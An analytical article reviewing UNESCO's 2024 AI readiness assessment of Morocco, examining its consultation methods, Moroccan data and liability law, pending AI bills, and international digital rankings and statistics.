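# Morocco's AI readiness assessment under UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

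## How UNESCO and Morocco carried out the assessment

In 2023 Morocco and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, assessed how well prepared the country was to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) ethically. UNESCO published the results in French in 2024 as *Maroc Rapport d’évaluation de l’état de préparation à l’intelligence artificielle* (the country report). The report draws on consultations with people who deal with AI in Morocco, a review of laws and policies, and statistics and international rankings. It ends with 17 recommendations to the government. Morocco had no national AI strategy at the time, and UNESCO presented the assessment as groundwork for one.

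### The Recommendation and its paragraph 49

The assessment stems from the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's 193 member states adopted on 23 November 2021. It is not a binding treaty, and states apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis" (UNESCO, 2022), through legislative or other steps that suit their constitutions. They should also involve businesses, universities and civil society, and make sure that each plays its part.

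The Recommendation covers eleven policy areas, including data, gender, culture, the environment, education, labour and health. It describes AI as systems that process data in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour, but gives no single definition, on the grounds that any definition would have to change with the technology. It treats governments both as regulators of AI and as "AI actors", since ministries also buy and run AI systems.

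The Recommendation is so broad that it means very different work for different countries, depending on whether they already have, for example, a data protection authority or a supercomputer. Paragraph 49 recognises that states will start from different stages of readiness, calls readiness "a dynamic status", and commits UNESCO to developing a method by which interested states can find out where they stand at a given moment. The assessment is therefore voluntary, and UNESCO expects countries to repeat it later.

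### How the questionnaire works

This commitment led to UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (RAM, 2023), which is essentially a long questionnaire with instructions. UNESCO's staff wrote a first draft, which more than 20 outside experts then discussed in five sub-groups, one for each dimension of readiness.

The questionnaire opens with five general questions, including which ministries are responsible for AI governance and whether the government tells people when an AI system makes decisions about them in a public service. The remaining questions fall under the five dimensions.

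| Dimension | Main subjects | Type of indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | AI policy, data protection and sharing, public purchasing, access to information, redress, online safety, digital skills of civil servants | Almost all qualitative |
| Social and cultural | Inclusion, public trust, environment, health, heritage and minority languages | Mixed |
| Scientific and educational | Research spending and output, AI talent, patents, schools and university courses | Mostly quantitative |
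| Economic | AI jobs and skills, company spending on AI, investment and exports | Almost all quantitative |
| Technical and infrastructural | Connectivity, technical standards, computing capacity, official statistics | Mostly quantitative |

Qualitative indicators are questions that the team answers in words, usually with a link to a document. One question, in the legal dimension, is whether the country has a law or policy on monitoring, redress and remedies for harm from AI systems. If it does, the team must add whether anyone has assessed how well it works, and whether regulators or courts can request information about a system's inner workings. If not, the team must say whether one is being prepared. These follow-up questions are useful because a country can have extensive laws but enforce them very little.

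A quantitative indicator is a figure, often taken from another organisation's database. One example is the gender gap in internet use. According to the instructions, the team should look up the gap on a website that tracks it and use the estimate from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. If there is no ITU estimate, the team should use one based on Facebook data.

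In UNESCO's view, this mixture sets the RAM apart from other readiness tools. But qualitative answers depend on who responds and how frank that person is, and figures can be wrong or outdated if the database behind them is. UNESCO acknowledges some of these limits. It accepts that a team may be unable to answer every question and asks only for enough information to cover each category. If an international database omits a country, the team may use local data, even if they are not fully comparable. UNESCO also says it does not aim to rank countries, though it leaves room for comparisons on particular topics.

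UNESCO does not give a formula for combining the answers into a single score, either. That seems wise, because a patent count and a privacy statute have little in common. But without a formula, the verdict on a country's readiness depends on the judgement of whoever writes up the answers.

An independent consultant or research organisation is meant to conduct the assessment with support from a national team. The team ideally includes UNESCO staff, the country's national commission for UNESCO, several ministries, academics, civil society and the private sector. The guidance for UNESCO's field offices also provides for a launch event, a mid-term workshop to deal with missing information, and a final workshop where a wider group comments on a draft.

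### From announcement to publication

Morocco officially announced on 23 March 2022 that it would apply the Recommendation, according to UNESCO. The North Africa Post's *Ethics and AI* reports that the education minister, Chakib Benmoussa, made the announcement in Rabat during a visit by Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general. *Morocco, UNESCO Pledge to Strengthen Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Latrech, 2022) quotes Ghita Mezzour, the minister delegate for digital transition and administrative reform, as promising that a national commission would monitor AI in the country and draw up a roadmap for applying the Recommendation.

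Mezzour chaired the first meeting of a steering committee on AI ethics on 10 November 2022, a month before UNESCO officially launched the RAM at a forum in Prague. UNESCO's support project for Morocco followed in April 2023, and the consultations ran from 24 July to 23 October that year. The country report's summary of key indicators is dated March 2024. UNESCO presented the finished report later that year at a national conference on AI in Rabat, which The North Africa Post covered in *UNESCO presents Morocco’s AI Readiness Assessment Report*.

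The social and human sciences unit of UNESCO's Maghreb office, headed by Armin Ibrisimovic, did most of UNESCO's share of the work. The government partner was Mezzour's Ministry of Digital Transition and Administrative Reform (the digital ministry), whose staff helped organise the workshops and collect information. UNESCO credits the lead expert, Saida Belouali, with a crucial role in applying the RAM, running the consultation workshops and writing the initial diagnosis and the country report. By UNESCO's count, another 23 ministries and government agencies took part in consultations and answered questionnaires.

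The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US philanthropy, funded the assessment as part of a four-country pilot. When UNESCO launched the first report, on Chile, it listed the pilot countries as Chile, Brazil, Senegal and Morocco. By then, UNESCO had related work under way in more than fifty countries. New assessments have continued to appear, including UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025).

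UNESCO says Morocco was the first country in Africa and the Arab states to complete the assessment and its national report. The North Africa Post reports that Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences, called Morocco the first African and Arab country to implement the Recommendation itself when she spoke at the Rabat launch. The first claim is easier to defend, because an assessment is an early step in implementation. Finishing it first also doesn't show that a country is especially ready for AI.

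### Who took part in the consultations

The process began with paper. The steering committee's partners circulated the RAM to representatives of the public and private sectors, and the replies served as a basis for discussion. Most of the consultation then took place in groups, with separate approaches to some experts from science, business and civil society. UNESCO gives these figures for the meetings of 2023:

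| Date | Meeting | Participants | Stakeholder bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | One workshop | 55 | 32 |
| 25 September | Steering committee | 19 | 10 |
| 17 and 18 October | Four workshops | 53 | 27 |
| 23 October | National conference: a plenary and four panels | 170 | 45 |

The participants add up to 297, while elsewhere the country report gives the figure as "more than 300" people. The small gap matters less than the fact that 297 counts attendances, so someone who went to both the July workshop and the October conference is counted twice.

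The last column suggests that this happened often. Its entries add up to 114 institutions, but Ramos writes in the foreword that participants came from about fifty, so the average institution was represented more than twice. Institutions may have sent different people each time, but AI policy in one country is a small field, and some people must have attended more than once. The four rows could therefore represent anywhere from 170 different people, the number at the largest meeting, to 297.

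The table also leaves out some meetings. UNESCO's list of the project's activities includes a national forum as well as the national conference, and two steering committee meetings where the table has one. The second committee meeting is presumably the one in November 2022. The forum's audience could easily take the number of attendances past 300, and perhaps the number of people too, but UNESCO gives neither a date nor a headcount for it. The October workshops drew about sixty people according to the text but 53 according to the table. The figure of "more than 300" is believable as a count of attendances but unproven as a count of individuals.

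The participants in Morocco were also mostly professionals. UNESCO reports a consultation of more than 300 people in Chile as well, but that number includes members of the general public. In Morocco, the invitations went to administrations, universities, companies, employers' bodies and civil society organisations. If all 23 ministries and agencies sent someone to the meetings, they made up nearly half of the institutions present.

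### What the participants disagreed about

The first major controversy UNESCO records is over regulation. Some participants worried about abusive collection of personal data and damage to fundamental freedoms. Others, especially those from industry, repeatedly expressed the fear that strict rules would stifle innovation. The proposed solution was regulation "agile" enough to keep pace with the technology. Both sides could accept this because it postpones the question of what a company may not do.

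Participants also worried about data. They wanted guarantees that data collected on a large scale would be secure and that access to it would be fair. Some regarded common data standards as an absolute priority, since without them nobody can check the quality of a data set, trace how it was assembled, or establish who is responsible for its faults. Participants also raised digital sovereignty, meaning the country's control over its own data, software and processes, and were especially concerned about cloud computing.

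Participants also argued that AI depends on fast, secure connections, cloud services and powerful computers, and they doubted that Morocco's infrastructure was adequate. They complained that expensive computing burdens companies that build or use AI. Employers' associations said that adoption was too slow and that it was time for concrete measures.

All of this is useful as a list of concerns, but it is much weaker as a measure of how widely they were held. The country report does not count the people behind each position, and it seldom identifies a speaker more closely than "stakeholders" or "industry". It also does not always distinguish the participants' views from the drafters' own. For instance, the passage on data includes the remark that predicting a person's next purchase is less risky than using AI in health care, but does not attribute it to any participant.

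UNESCO acknowledges that the consultation does not have the value of a poll, because the organisers assembled the group from varied sources and cannot correct for the bias of relying on volunteers. People who spend a day discussing AI policy are likely to care more about AI than the average Moroccan, and may have more to gain from it. UNESCO still judged the consultation solid enough to use, given the participation rate.

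This defence is not fully convincing. UNESCO's account of the process gives the number of people who took part but not the number invited, so a participation rate cannot be calculated from it. Even a very high rate would mean only that few of those invited stayed away, and would not make up for an unbalanced invitation list. The same chapter calls the resulting overview "representative" of the various perspectives, which is true only in the loose sense that several sectors took part.

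### A government helping to assess itself

The remaining difficulty is the design of the exercise. Much of the RAM concerns whether the government has passed laws, funded programmes, or checked that its policies work. Officials therefore had an obvious interest in a favourable result, yet a Moroccan ministry chaired the steering committee, helped to run the workshops and collected part of the information.

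UNESCO has a case for working this way. Under the RAM's guidance, field offices should secure and keep high-level political support so that the team can deal with government agencies unhindered, and the team may need to go back to senior officials halfway through if some data prove hard to get. An outside assessor without contacts in the ministries would be more independent but would probably learn less. The recommendations are not binding, so their implementation depends on officials who regard the findings as partly their own. UNESCO credits the digital ministry's team with making that national ownership possible.

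Both considerations are real, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. The tone of the launch also did not suggest much distance between the assessors and the government they were assessing. According to The North Africa Post, Ramos told the Rabat conference that political will and leadership were "placing Morocco as a leading center for AI investment". Mezzour described the report as part of the government's own digital development strategy. The report is less flattering than the speeches. It lists missing laws and policies and includes rankings in which Morocco does poorly.

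The conflict affects some of the evidence more than the rest. Anyone can check a statement about a Moroccan statute against its text, and most of the international rankings come from organisations outside the ministry's control. Statements that officials made in a workshop about their own departments' work are much harder to check.

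## What the review of laws and policies found

UNESCO found that Morocco has a solid set of general laws on data and digital activity but almost none written for AI. Ministers have since announced several bills, but Morocco still had no AI law in November 2026.

### The laws that already apply to AI

UNESCO starts with a tracker kept by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, which records whether a country has laws on electronic transactions, consumer protection, data protection and cybercrime. Morocco has all four, and UNESCO notes that Tunisia, India and the United Arab Emirates each have fewer. But the tracker shows only whether a law exists, so an old or weak data law counts as much as a strict new one.

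The most important of these laws for AI is Law 09-08 of 2009, on the protection of personal data. It generally requires consent before anyone processes a person's data. People also have the right to know who is using their data, why, and who will receive it. They can have errors corrected and object to the use of their data. The national data protection commission (CNDP) supervises compliance. The same duties apply when a company uses personal data to train an AI system, such as a hiring system trained on job applicants' files.

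Law 31-13 lets citizens and legal foreign residents request information that public bodies hold. Someone could in principle use it to ask a ministry how it tested an AI system, but a ministry that rents a system from a company may hold very little information about how the system works.

Law 05-20 on cybersecurity protects information systems against attack, and its implementing decree provides for a national cybersecurity authority and a strategic committee. The law would apply if someone hacked a hospital's diagnostic software, but it is much less useful if the software works as designed and still makes more mistakes with women than with men.

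Morocco also joined Convention 108, an international treaty on personal data, in 2019. UNESCO expects this to lead to changes in Law 09-08. Negotiators had agreed on an updated version of the treaty in 2018, partly to address algorithms. UNESCO mentions the update but doesn't say whether Morocco has accepted it.

General laws can apply to AI even if they were not written with it in mind. For example, CNDP's *Les dix impératifs à respecter durant les opérations et les consultations électorales* (2026) lists ten rules for elections, one of which is to flag any content produced by AI. The commission bases this rule on a 2018 article of the penal code and on the organic law governing the House of Representatives.

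### No AI law, but several attempts

UNESCO found no Moroccan law devoted to AI. This was not unusual in 2023, when the European Union was still completing its AI Act. UNESCO considered that existing rules on discrimination, individual freedoms, free expression and personal data could address some of the issues AI raises, and that new problems would require new legal debates.

The most ambitious attempt since then is Digital X.0, a draft framework law that Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, then the digital minister, unveiled in October 2025. It would cover AI, data governance and digital identity. CADE Project's *Morocco introduces Digital X.0 law to drive AI governance and digital sovereignty* describes it as Morocco's first attempt to embed AI governance in national policy, with principles for algorithms in public administration and business. *Morocco Drafts Landmark Law to Govern AI, Data, and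 Digital Identity* (Njoya, 2025) reports that by early November 2025 the draft was with the General Secretariat of the Government, which examines bills before ministers adopt them.

Progress then seems to have slowed. In the summer of 2026, Le 360's *Souveraineté numérique* reported that Seghrouchni had admitted a crucial bill on digital resilience was proving hard to pass. This may well have been Digital X.0, which, according to Yabiladi, she had called a cornerstone of the country's cybersecurity strategy, but the two could be separate texts.

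In June 2026, the ministry was also preparing a bill on digital administration with provisions on the use of AI, according to وغزو (2026) in *السغروشني تكشف تفاصيل مشروع قانون الإدارة الرقمية ومبادرات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Hanaa Belkheir was promoting a separate bill to create a national AI agency, as Chaker (2026) reported in *Proposition de loi pour créer une Agence nationale de l’IA*.

Seghrouchni's successor, Ahmed Rahhou, heads a new ministry with AI in its name. Hespress' *المغرب يتجه نحو تقنين الذكاء الاصطناعي.. رحو يحذر من مخاطر المنع* (2026) reports that he told a parliamentary committee on 10 November that Morocco had begun work on a framework for AI. He argued that banning the tools would be the most dangerous choice because people would keep using them without guidance.

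A week later Rahhou gave more detail in an interview, published as Hespress' *المغرب يخطط لتقنين الذكاء الاصطناعي دون التزامات على الشركات العالمية* (2026). The law would forbid some uses of AI, require authorisation, a declaration or monitoring for others, and leave the rest unrestricted. It would forbid using someone's voice or image without consent. Rahhou thought Morocco would probably also reject social scoring, in which a state gives citizens points for their behaviour. But he said the law would place no obligations on the global companies that provide AI services, and that it was still being considered and discussed. It is unclear how the law relates to Digital X.0.

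Rahhou said that every country with an AI law, including those in the European Union, focuses on use in this way. This is only partly true of the EU, whose AI Act forbids some uses and restricts others but also imposes duties on developers, including those of general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT. A Moroccan law without such duties could punish a person who makes a fake video of a neighbour, but it would do little about problems in how a foreign company had trained or tested its model.

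### A data law from 2009

UNESCO's main criticism of Law 09-08 is that it does not address inferred data, meaning information about a person that a system works out from other data. For example, a system that has only a shop's record of a customer's purchases might infer from a change in them that she is pregnant, even though she never told the shop.

This causes trouble because many of the law's protections apply when an organisation collects data, which is when it should explain its purpose and obtain consent. Inferences are not collected, so there is no obvious moment to ask for consent. The difficulty is greater if the original data were anonymous, and therefore outside the law, until a system combined them and linked the result to a person. UNESCO adds that machine-learning systems are often opaque, so even a company that wants to explain why it processes someone's data may be unable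 to do so precisely.

The gap in Law 09-08 is probably narrower than UNESCO suggests. The law defines personal data as information of any kind about an identified or identifiable person, which seems to include a prediction that a named customer is pregnant. A court could therefore hold that she has the right to correct the prediction. But the law lacks clear rules on whether a company may make such a prediction and when it must tell her. UNESCO says the law needs updating but proposes no wording. Its more concrete suggestion is to pilot data trusts, in which a trustee manages pooled data.

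According to El Khyat (2026), in *Morocco wants to update its data privacy laws for the AI era*, the CNDP and the justice ministry have drafted amendments to adapt the data privacy law to AI, blockchain and precision medicine, and these have reached the General Secretariat of the Government. As of 23 November 2026, the government had published neither the full text nor a timetable, so it was unclear whether the amendments covered inferred data.

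### Public purchases of AI

Governments buy much of the AI they use. Public procurement amounts to an estimated 15 to 17% of Morocco's GDP, a figure UNESCO takes from a 2019 publication by Morocco's anti-corruption body and the OECD. The estimate covers all public purchases, so it shows how much influence the state has as a buyer but not how much it spends on AI.

UNESCO found no rules specific to buying AI. The general procurement rules, which aim to keep competition fair and prevent corruption and conflicts of interest, also apply to AI. But an honest tender can still leave a ministry with a system it cannot inspect. Rules written for AI might require the supplier to disclose error rates for different groups of people, keep records of the system's outputs, or let an independent expert examine the system.

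UNESCO also relied on an outdated procurement decree. It cites the decree of 20 March 2013 as governing public contracts, but a new decree of March 2023 replaced it from 1 September that year, before most of the consultation meetings took place and well before UNESCO published the country report. The main finding probably still holds, since the new decree is also general. But the new decree introduced competitive dialogue, in which a public body works out a solution with the candidates before they submit final offers. UNESCO's review doesn't mention this procedure, which could suit AI projects because buyers often don't know in advance what is technically possible.

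The gap may soon matter more because Rahhou wants to give private AI companies and start-ups better access to public contracts, as he told the committee in November 2026, according to Hespress. The digital administration bill might set conditions for how officials use what they buy, which is separate from what suppliers must provide.

### Who pays when an AI system causes harm

Victims of damage caused by AI systems in Morocco can already sue under the ordinary law of civil liability, according to UNESCO's country report, but it is unclear whether they have a realistic chance of winning. In the report's foreword, Gabriela Ramos overstates the gap when she writes that Morocco has no liability regime for attributing such damage and securing compensation.

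Suppose a hospital in Rabat uses software to read chest scans. The software marks a patient's scan as clear, and a busy radiologist accepts the result. Eight months later, another doctor finds a tumour that was visible on the original scan. The hospital bought the software from a Moroccan company, which had built it on a model that a foreign developer trained on images from several other organisations.

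UNESCO lists three grounds for compensation under Morocco's code of obligations and contracts: fault, responsibility for things, and defective products. UNESCO dates the code to 1993, but it dates from 1913, and the decree UNESCO cites only added to one of its articles.

| Route | Who might have to pay | What the patient must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The radiologist, the hospital or a supplier | Careless or wrongful conduct, harm, and a causal link between them |
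| Responsibility for things | Whoever had custody of the software | That the software directly caused the harm |
| Defective products | The producer | That a defect in the software caused the harm |

Proving fault is the most familiar route. If the hospital is public, the patient would sue in an administrative court and argue that the service had failed her. But a radiologist who relies on software with a good record has not obviously been careless. The foreign developer might have been, for example by training the model on too few images from older scanners, but the patient cannot find out because the developer holds the training records and test results.

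Under responsibility for things, a victim does not have to prove carelessness. A person who has custody of a thing is liable for the damage it directly causes, unless they show both that they did everything necessary to prevent the damage and that it was caused by an accident, force majeure or the victim's own fault. This rule helps people hurt by physical objects such as falling roof tiles, but it is harder to apply to diagnostic software. A court would first have to decide whether a program is a "thing", and then whether its custodian is the hospital that uses it or the company that can change it remotely. The hospital's lawyers would also argue that the software did not directly cause the damage, because a doctor made the final decision.

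Under the rules on defective products, which Morocco added to the code in 2011, the patient does not have to prove that the producer was careless. She does have to prove that the software was defective, and one wrong answer is not enough, because even excellent diagnostic software misses some tumours, as do radiologists. To show that this program was less safe than people could reasonably expect, she would need its error rates for similar patients, and perhaps access to the exact version that analysed her scan. The supplier may have updated the software several times since then. The supplier could also argue that the law's definition of a product does not cover software that runs on someone else's computers.

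With so many companies involved, each defendant can blame another. The hospital may blame the Moroccan supplier, the supplier may blame the foreign developer, and the developer may blame the images it received or the hospital's scanner. Even if the patient identifies who was at fault, she must still show that an earlier diagnosis would have improved her chances. Patients face this difficulty in ordinary medical cases too, and no AI law will remove it.

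UNESCO says the main obstacles for victims are the complexity of AI systems and the number of actors involved. It also quotes F. El Idrissi, who argued in 2023 that Morocco should modernise its law of obligations and contracts without abandoning the basic principles of civil liability. It cites a warning, in a report for the International Telecommunication Union, that developing countries may lack people with the skills to detect and understand harm from AI. The patient would gain little from a right to see the evidence if she could not find an expert to interpret it.

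### A remedy based on a proposal that failed

In recommendation 4, UNESCO suggests that Morocco consider creating a liability regime specific to AI and updating the code. It offers a European Commission proposal as a starting point. The proposal's two main elements are a presumption of causality and easier access to evidence.

The Commission had proposed this directive in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company had breached a relevant duty, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed that the breach had caused the output. The company could then have tried to rebut that presumption.

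In the invented case, the patient might have learned through disclosure that the developer had skipped a required test on images from older scanners. She would not have needed to show how this led the model to miss her tumour, but she would still have had to prove both the breach and the harm the missed tumour caused her.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it completed the withdrawal that October. UNESCO could not have known this in 2024, but Morocco can no longer use the proposal as a ready-made European model.

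Both ideas survive in another EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024. It expressly treats software as a product and lets courts order disclosure. Judges may also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It looks like a better model for Morocco than the withdrawn proposal, because the Moroccan code already has articles on defective products that parliament could amend instead of creating a separate regime for AI. The main drawback is that product rules do little about a hospital that misuses software that isn't defective.

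Seghrouchni returned to the subject in Geneva on 7 July 2026, while still digital minister. According to Maroc.ma's *المغرب يدعو إلى إرساء نموذج جديد لمساءلة أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي الوكيلة*, she called for a new model of accountability for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. She said liability for them was probably one of the decade's biggest legal challenges. When several agents each handle part of a process, no single human directly makes the final decision, and it may be impossible to tell where or when an error occurred. Morocco handles about 52 million administrative transactions a year, so tracing a failure to its source would be very hard.

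Her diagnosis largely matches UNESCO's, applied to newer technology, though part of it is unhelpful. She spoke of how hard it is to decide which agent should bear responsibility, but an agent is software and cannot pay compensation. The law has to hold a person, a company or a public body responsible. It can do this without identifying where the error occurred, for instance by making whoever deploys the system pay first and recover the money from suppliers later.

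Rahhou's plan would only partly help the patient. If the law required authorisation for diagnostic software and the hospital had not obtained it, she would have much clearer evidence of fault. But with no obligations on global providers, she would probably find it easier to sue the hospital or the Moroccan supplier than the company that built the model.

### Missing policies and the "equivalent" strategy

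UNESCO found gaps in Morocco's policies as well as its laws. The country had a national sustainable development strategy, a framework law on the environment and a long-term plan to cut greenhouse gas emissions, but UNESCO found nothing in them on the impact of AI, such as the electricity and water that data centres use. The government has begun to acknowledge the issue. allAfrica's *Maroc* (2026), an article from the newspaper Libération, reports that the finance bill for 2027 lists AI's use of energy and water among the technology's risks.

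Morocco put 7,000 items of national heritage on an online portal in 2019 and later opened another cultural platform, but no policy gave AI a role in preserving heritage or local languages. On gender, ministries ran individual programmes, including digital training through a network for equality in the civil service, but had no cross-sector policy to close the digital gap between women and men.

The largest gap was the lack of a national AI strategy. UNESCO states in several places that Morocco had none, but also that the country had put in place measures "equivalent" to one, covering many aspects of digital transformation.

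Morocco does not appear to have had the equivalent of an AI strategy. The digital strategies it had adopted since 2005 improved things that AI needs, such as internet access and public data. It had also spent 50 million dirhams on an AI research programme, opened specialised schools and set up a steering committee on AI ethics. But an AI strategy would normally say which uses of AI the country wants to prioritise, who is responsible, how much money is available and how anyone will measure progress. UNESCO reports that Morocco had announced no AI approach for particular sectors and had no figure for public spending on AI research. It also recommends linking AI to the coming digital strategy so that the country does not proceed without clear direction, which suggests that existing policies did not provide one.

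### What reading the laws leaves out

The review mostly lists laws and policies. UNESCO explains what rights people have under Law 09-08, but not how many complaints the CNDP receives, how often it imposes penalties, or whether anyone has used the law against an AI system. UNESCO also describes the right to information under Law 31-13 without saying how many requests officials answer, and the right means little if they ignore requests. The RAM includes questions about how well some laws work in practice, so the lack of such evidence is a weakness of this country report more than of the method.

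The errors about the procurement decree and the date of the code are also a reason for caution. In its list of laws, UNESCO attributes Convention 108 to the European Union, but it is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a separate organisation. None of these errors overturns a major finding, but they suggest that nobody checked the legal passages closely enough before publication.

A more serious omission is the lack of any recommendation on Law 09-08's exemption for data that authorities collect and process for national defence or for internal and external security. UNESCO quotes the exemption, and warns elsewhere that facial recognition surveillance could violate civil rights. Security services are among the most likely users of such systems. Law 31-13 also excludes information about defence and security, so a person who suspects that a security agency has identified them with facial recognition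 may be unable to use either law to find out.

Some exemption is reasonable, since police cannot ask for a suspect's consent before investigating. But many countries that exempt security work from ordinary data rules subject it to other controls, such as a judge's approval or an independent inspector. UNESCO does not examine whether Morocco has equivalent safeguards for AI. The pending revision of Law 09-08 could narrow the exemption, but the government has not published the text, so nobody outside the process can tell whether it does.

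## What the statistics and rankings show

According to the figures in the country report, Morocco has widespread internet access and many engineering graduates, but little money for AI research or AI companies. Most of the figures measure digital development in general. Many date from 2022 or earlier, before ChatGPT and similar tools came into wide use, so they are a poor guide to how Moroccans use AI now.

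### The international rankings

UNESCO relies mainly on five rankings, and only the first is about AI.

| Ranking | What it measures | Morocco's place |
|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index, 2023 | How ready governments are to use AI in public services | 88th of 193 |
| Open Data Inventory, 2022 | How complete official statistics are, and how easily anyone can download and reuse them | 35th of 195 |
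| Global Cybersecurity Index, 2020 | Cybersecurity laws, technical measures, organisation, training and cooperation | 50th of 194 |
| UN E-Government Development Index, 2022 | Online public services, telecommunications and education | 101st of 193 |
| UN E-Participation Index, 2022 | Whether governments inform and consult people online and involve them in decisions | 128th of 193 |

The consultancy Oxford Insights compiles the AI readiness index. Its 2023 edition used 39 indicators in three groups, according to the news site Assahifa. Morocco scored 56.79 out of 100 for data and infrastructure, 37.54 for government and 35.69 for its technology sector. Its overall score of 43.34 is the average of the three, so the infrastructure score partly offset the two lower ones. Morocco had no national AI strategy, which lowers a country's government score.

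UNESCO puts Morocco sixth in Africa. That matches the list in Barlaman Today's *Morocco closes in on African top five for government AI readiness index* (2023), where Mauritius, Egypt, South Africa, Tunisia and Rwanda rank above Morocco. Assahifa ranked it fifth because it left out Rwanda.

Morocco ranked around 86th in the 2025 edition, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Morocco Climbs 14 Places in Government AI Readiness Index 2025*. Assahifa's *Morocco Climbs 14 Spots in 2025 Government AI Readiness Index, Minister Says* reports that Seghrouchni credited the 14-place rise to national AI initiatives. But a rise of 14 places to 86th means that Morocco ranked around 100th in 2024, about 12 places lower than in 2023. Its net gain since 2023 was therefore about two places.

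Even that comparison is unreliable, because Oxford Insights has changed its method. Telegraph.ng's *Nigeria ranks 72nd globally in 2025 government AI readiness index* reports that the 2025 edition has 69 indicators in six groups. With so many new indicators, a country's rank can change even if the country has done nothing differently. Egypt also rose 14 places that year, to 51st of 195, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. Moroccan policy may well have helped, but the ranks alone cannot show by how much.

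The UN's e-government index is the average of three indices covering online services, telecommunications and human capital (UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, 2024). Morocco's score rose only about 3% between 2020 and 2022, from 0.5729 to 0.5915, though UNESCO calls this progress notable. Online services held Morocco back, and Tunisia scored higher on them with similar telecommunications.

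Morocco has since risen in the United Nations rankings, reaching 90th in e-government and 102nd in participation in 2024. In the 2026 edition, it ranked 89th in e-government and second in Africa (Zouiten, 2026, *Morocco Ranks Second in Africa in UN’s 2026 E-Government Index*). This is still below its e-government rankings of 82nd in 2014 and 85th in 2016, before it fell to 110th in 2018.

The UN revises its method for every edition, so a change of one or two places means very little. A government also has to keep improving its services to hold its rank, because other countries are improving too. The average score rose by 4.6% worldwide and by 10.5% in Africa between 2024 and 2026, according to Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026).

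The cybersecurity ranking, in which Morocco came 50th, is from the ITU. Morocco scored 82.41 out of 100. It did best on law and international cooperation, with more than 18 points out of 20 for each, and worst on organisation, with 12.37. In its 2024 edition the ITU replaced the ranking with five tiers and put Morocco in the top one. Agence Afrique's *Cyber-sécurité* (2026) reports that Morocco came 43rd of 155 countries in a 2026 ranking by Estonia's e-Governance Academy. Because the two rankings come from different organisations, they don't show that Morocco rose from 50th to 43rd.

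### Good open data, poor participation

Morocco ranked 35th for open data and 128th for online participation in the same year. UNESCO treats the open data ranking as a sign of commitment to transparency and barely comments on the participation ranking.

The two rankings measure different activities. Open Data Watch, which produces the inventory, checks whether a country publishes official statistics on subjects such as health, trade and energy, and whether people can download them in a usable format and reuse them freely. A competent statistics office can do most of this by itself. The UN checks whether government websites let people comment on policies and take part in decisions, which requires many ministries to ask for opinions and, ideally, act on them. A government can therefore publish excellent statistics without consulting the public online about its policies.

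AI developers need data, and people need a way to object before a ministry starts using an AI system to decide who gets a benefit. The participation score suggests that in 2022 Morocco was much further behind in giving people a way to object than in providing data.

The open data rank also covers only what a country publishes. The World Bank's statistical indicators, which UNESCO cites too, give Morocco 86 out of 100 for its data products but 60 for data sources, such as censuses and surveys, and 45 for data infrastructure. Someone training an AI system on Moroccan data could still find that the data they need does not exist.

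### Women, men and the internet

Women made up 42.2% of Morocco's engineering graduates in 2018, one of the highest shares in the world, compared with 26.1% in France and 20.4% in the United States. UNESCO's summary misstates this as 42% of girls graduating in engineering. The 42.2% figure covers all engineering, and some of these graduates will have gone into other fields or moved abroad.

UNESCO calls the gap in internet use between Moroccan women and men "negligible" in one chapter of its assessment and "significant" in the summary, because it draws on two conflicting sources.

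In a 2022 survey by ANRT, the telecommunications regulator, 88.0% of women and 91.8% of men said they used the internet. The ratio of women's use to men's was about 0.96, where 1 would mean equality.

The second is Digital Gender Gaps, a research project at the University of Oxford, which put the ratio at about 0.78 in 2023. If 91.8% of men were online, that would mean only about 72% of women were. The gap is the difference between the ratio and 1, or about 22%, but UNESCO gives it as 0.782, which could give the impression that women are almost absent from the internet.

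Digital Gender Gaps estimates how many women and men in Morocco are online from Facebook's advertising data, without interviewing anyone there. Facebook tells advertisers roughly how many women and men of each age they can reach in a country. The researchers compare these numbers with the population and make their estimates using a statistical model fitted to countries that have reliable surveys.

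UNESCO attributes the ratio of 0.782 to Digital Gender Gaps in the foreword and to the ITU in the summary, and gives it as 0.785 in a later chapter. The ratio almost certainly comes from Facebook data, because UNESCO charts it at several points a year and national surveys are done at most once a year.

The regulator's survey is better evidence of whether women go online at all. A Moroccan woman who uses WhatsApp every day but has no Facebook account counts as an internet user in the survey and is missing from Facebook's audience. The model should correct for this on average, but it may correct badly for a particular country. But the survey counts occasional users the same as people who work online all day, so it could miss differences in how much women and men use the internet.

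The same survey shows a wider gap in equipment, with 26.4% of women having a computer or tablet, compared with 33.8% of men. This may matter more for AI than the gap in internet use, since it is hard to learn programming or data analysis on a phone.

### The rural gap

Almost every Moroccan household, urban or rural, has a mobile phone. The gap in ownership between urban and rural households is wider for more expensive equipment.

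| Households with | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| A mobile phone | 100% | 99.9% |
| A smartphone | 94% | 84.7% |
| An internet connection | 91.6% | 77.3% |
| A computer or tablet | 82.7% | 48.1% |

UNESCO says that the digital gap between urban and rural areas is generally shrinking, and mobile phones have helped. But more than half of rural households still had no computer or tablet. People in these households may be able to ask a chatbot about a crop disease on a smartphone but have no suitable device for an online course in data science.

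### Research and teaching

Morocco spends about 0.75% of its GDP on research and development, while the world average is close to 2%. UNESCO describes the figure as public spending but also says it comes mainly from the public sector, which implies that it includes some private money. The country has 1,708 researchers per million people, compared with 1,772 in Tunisia and 2,916 in Brazil.

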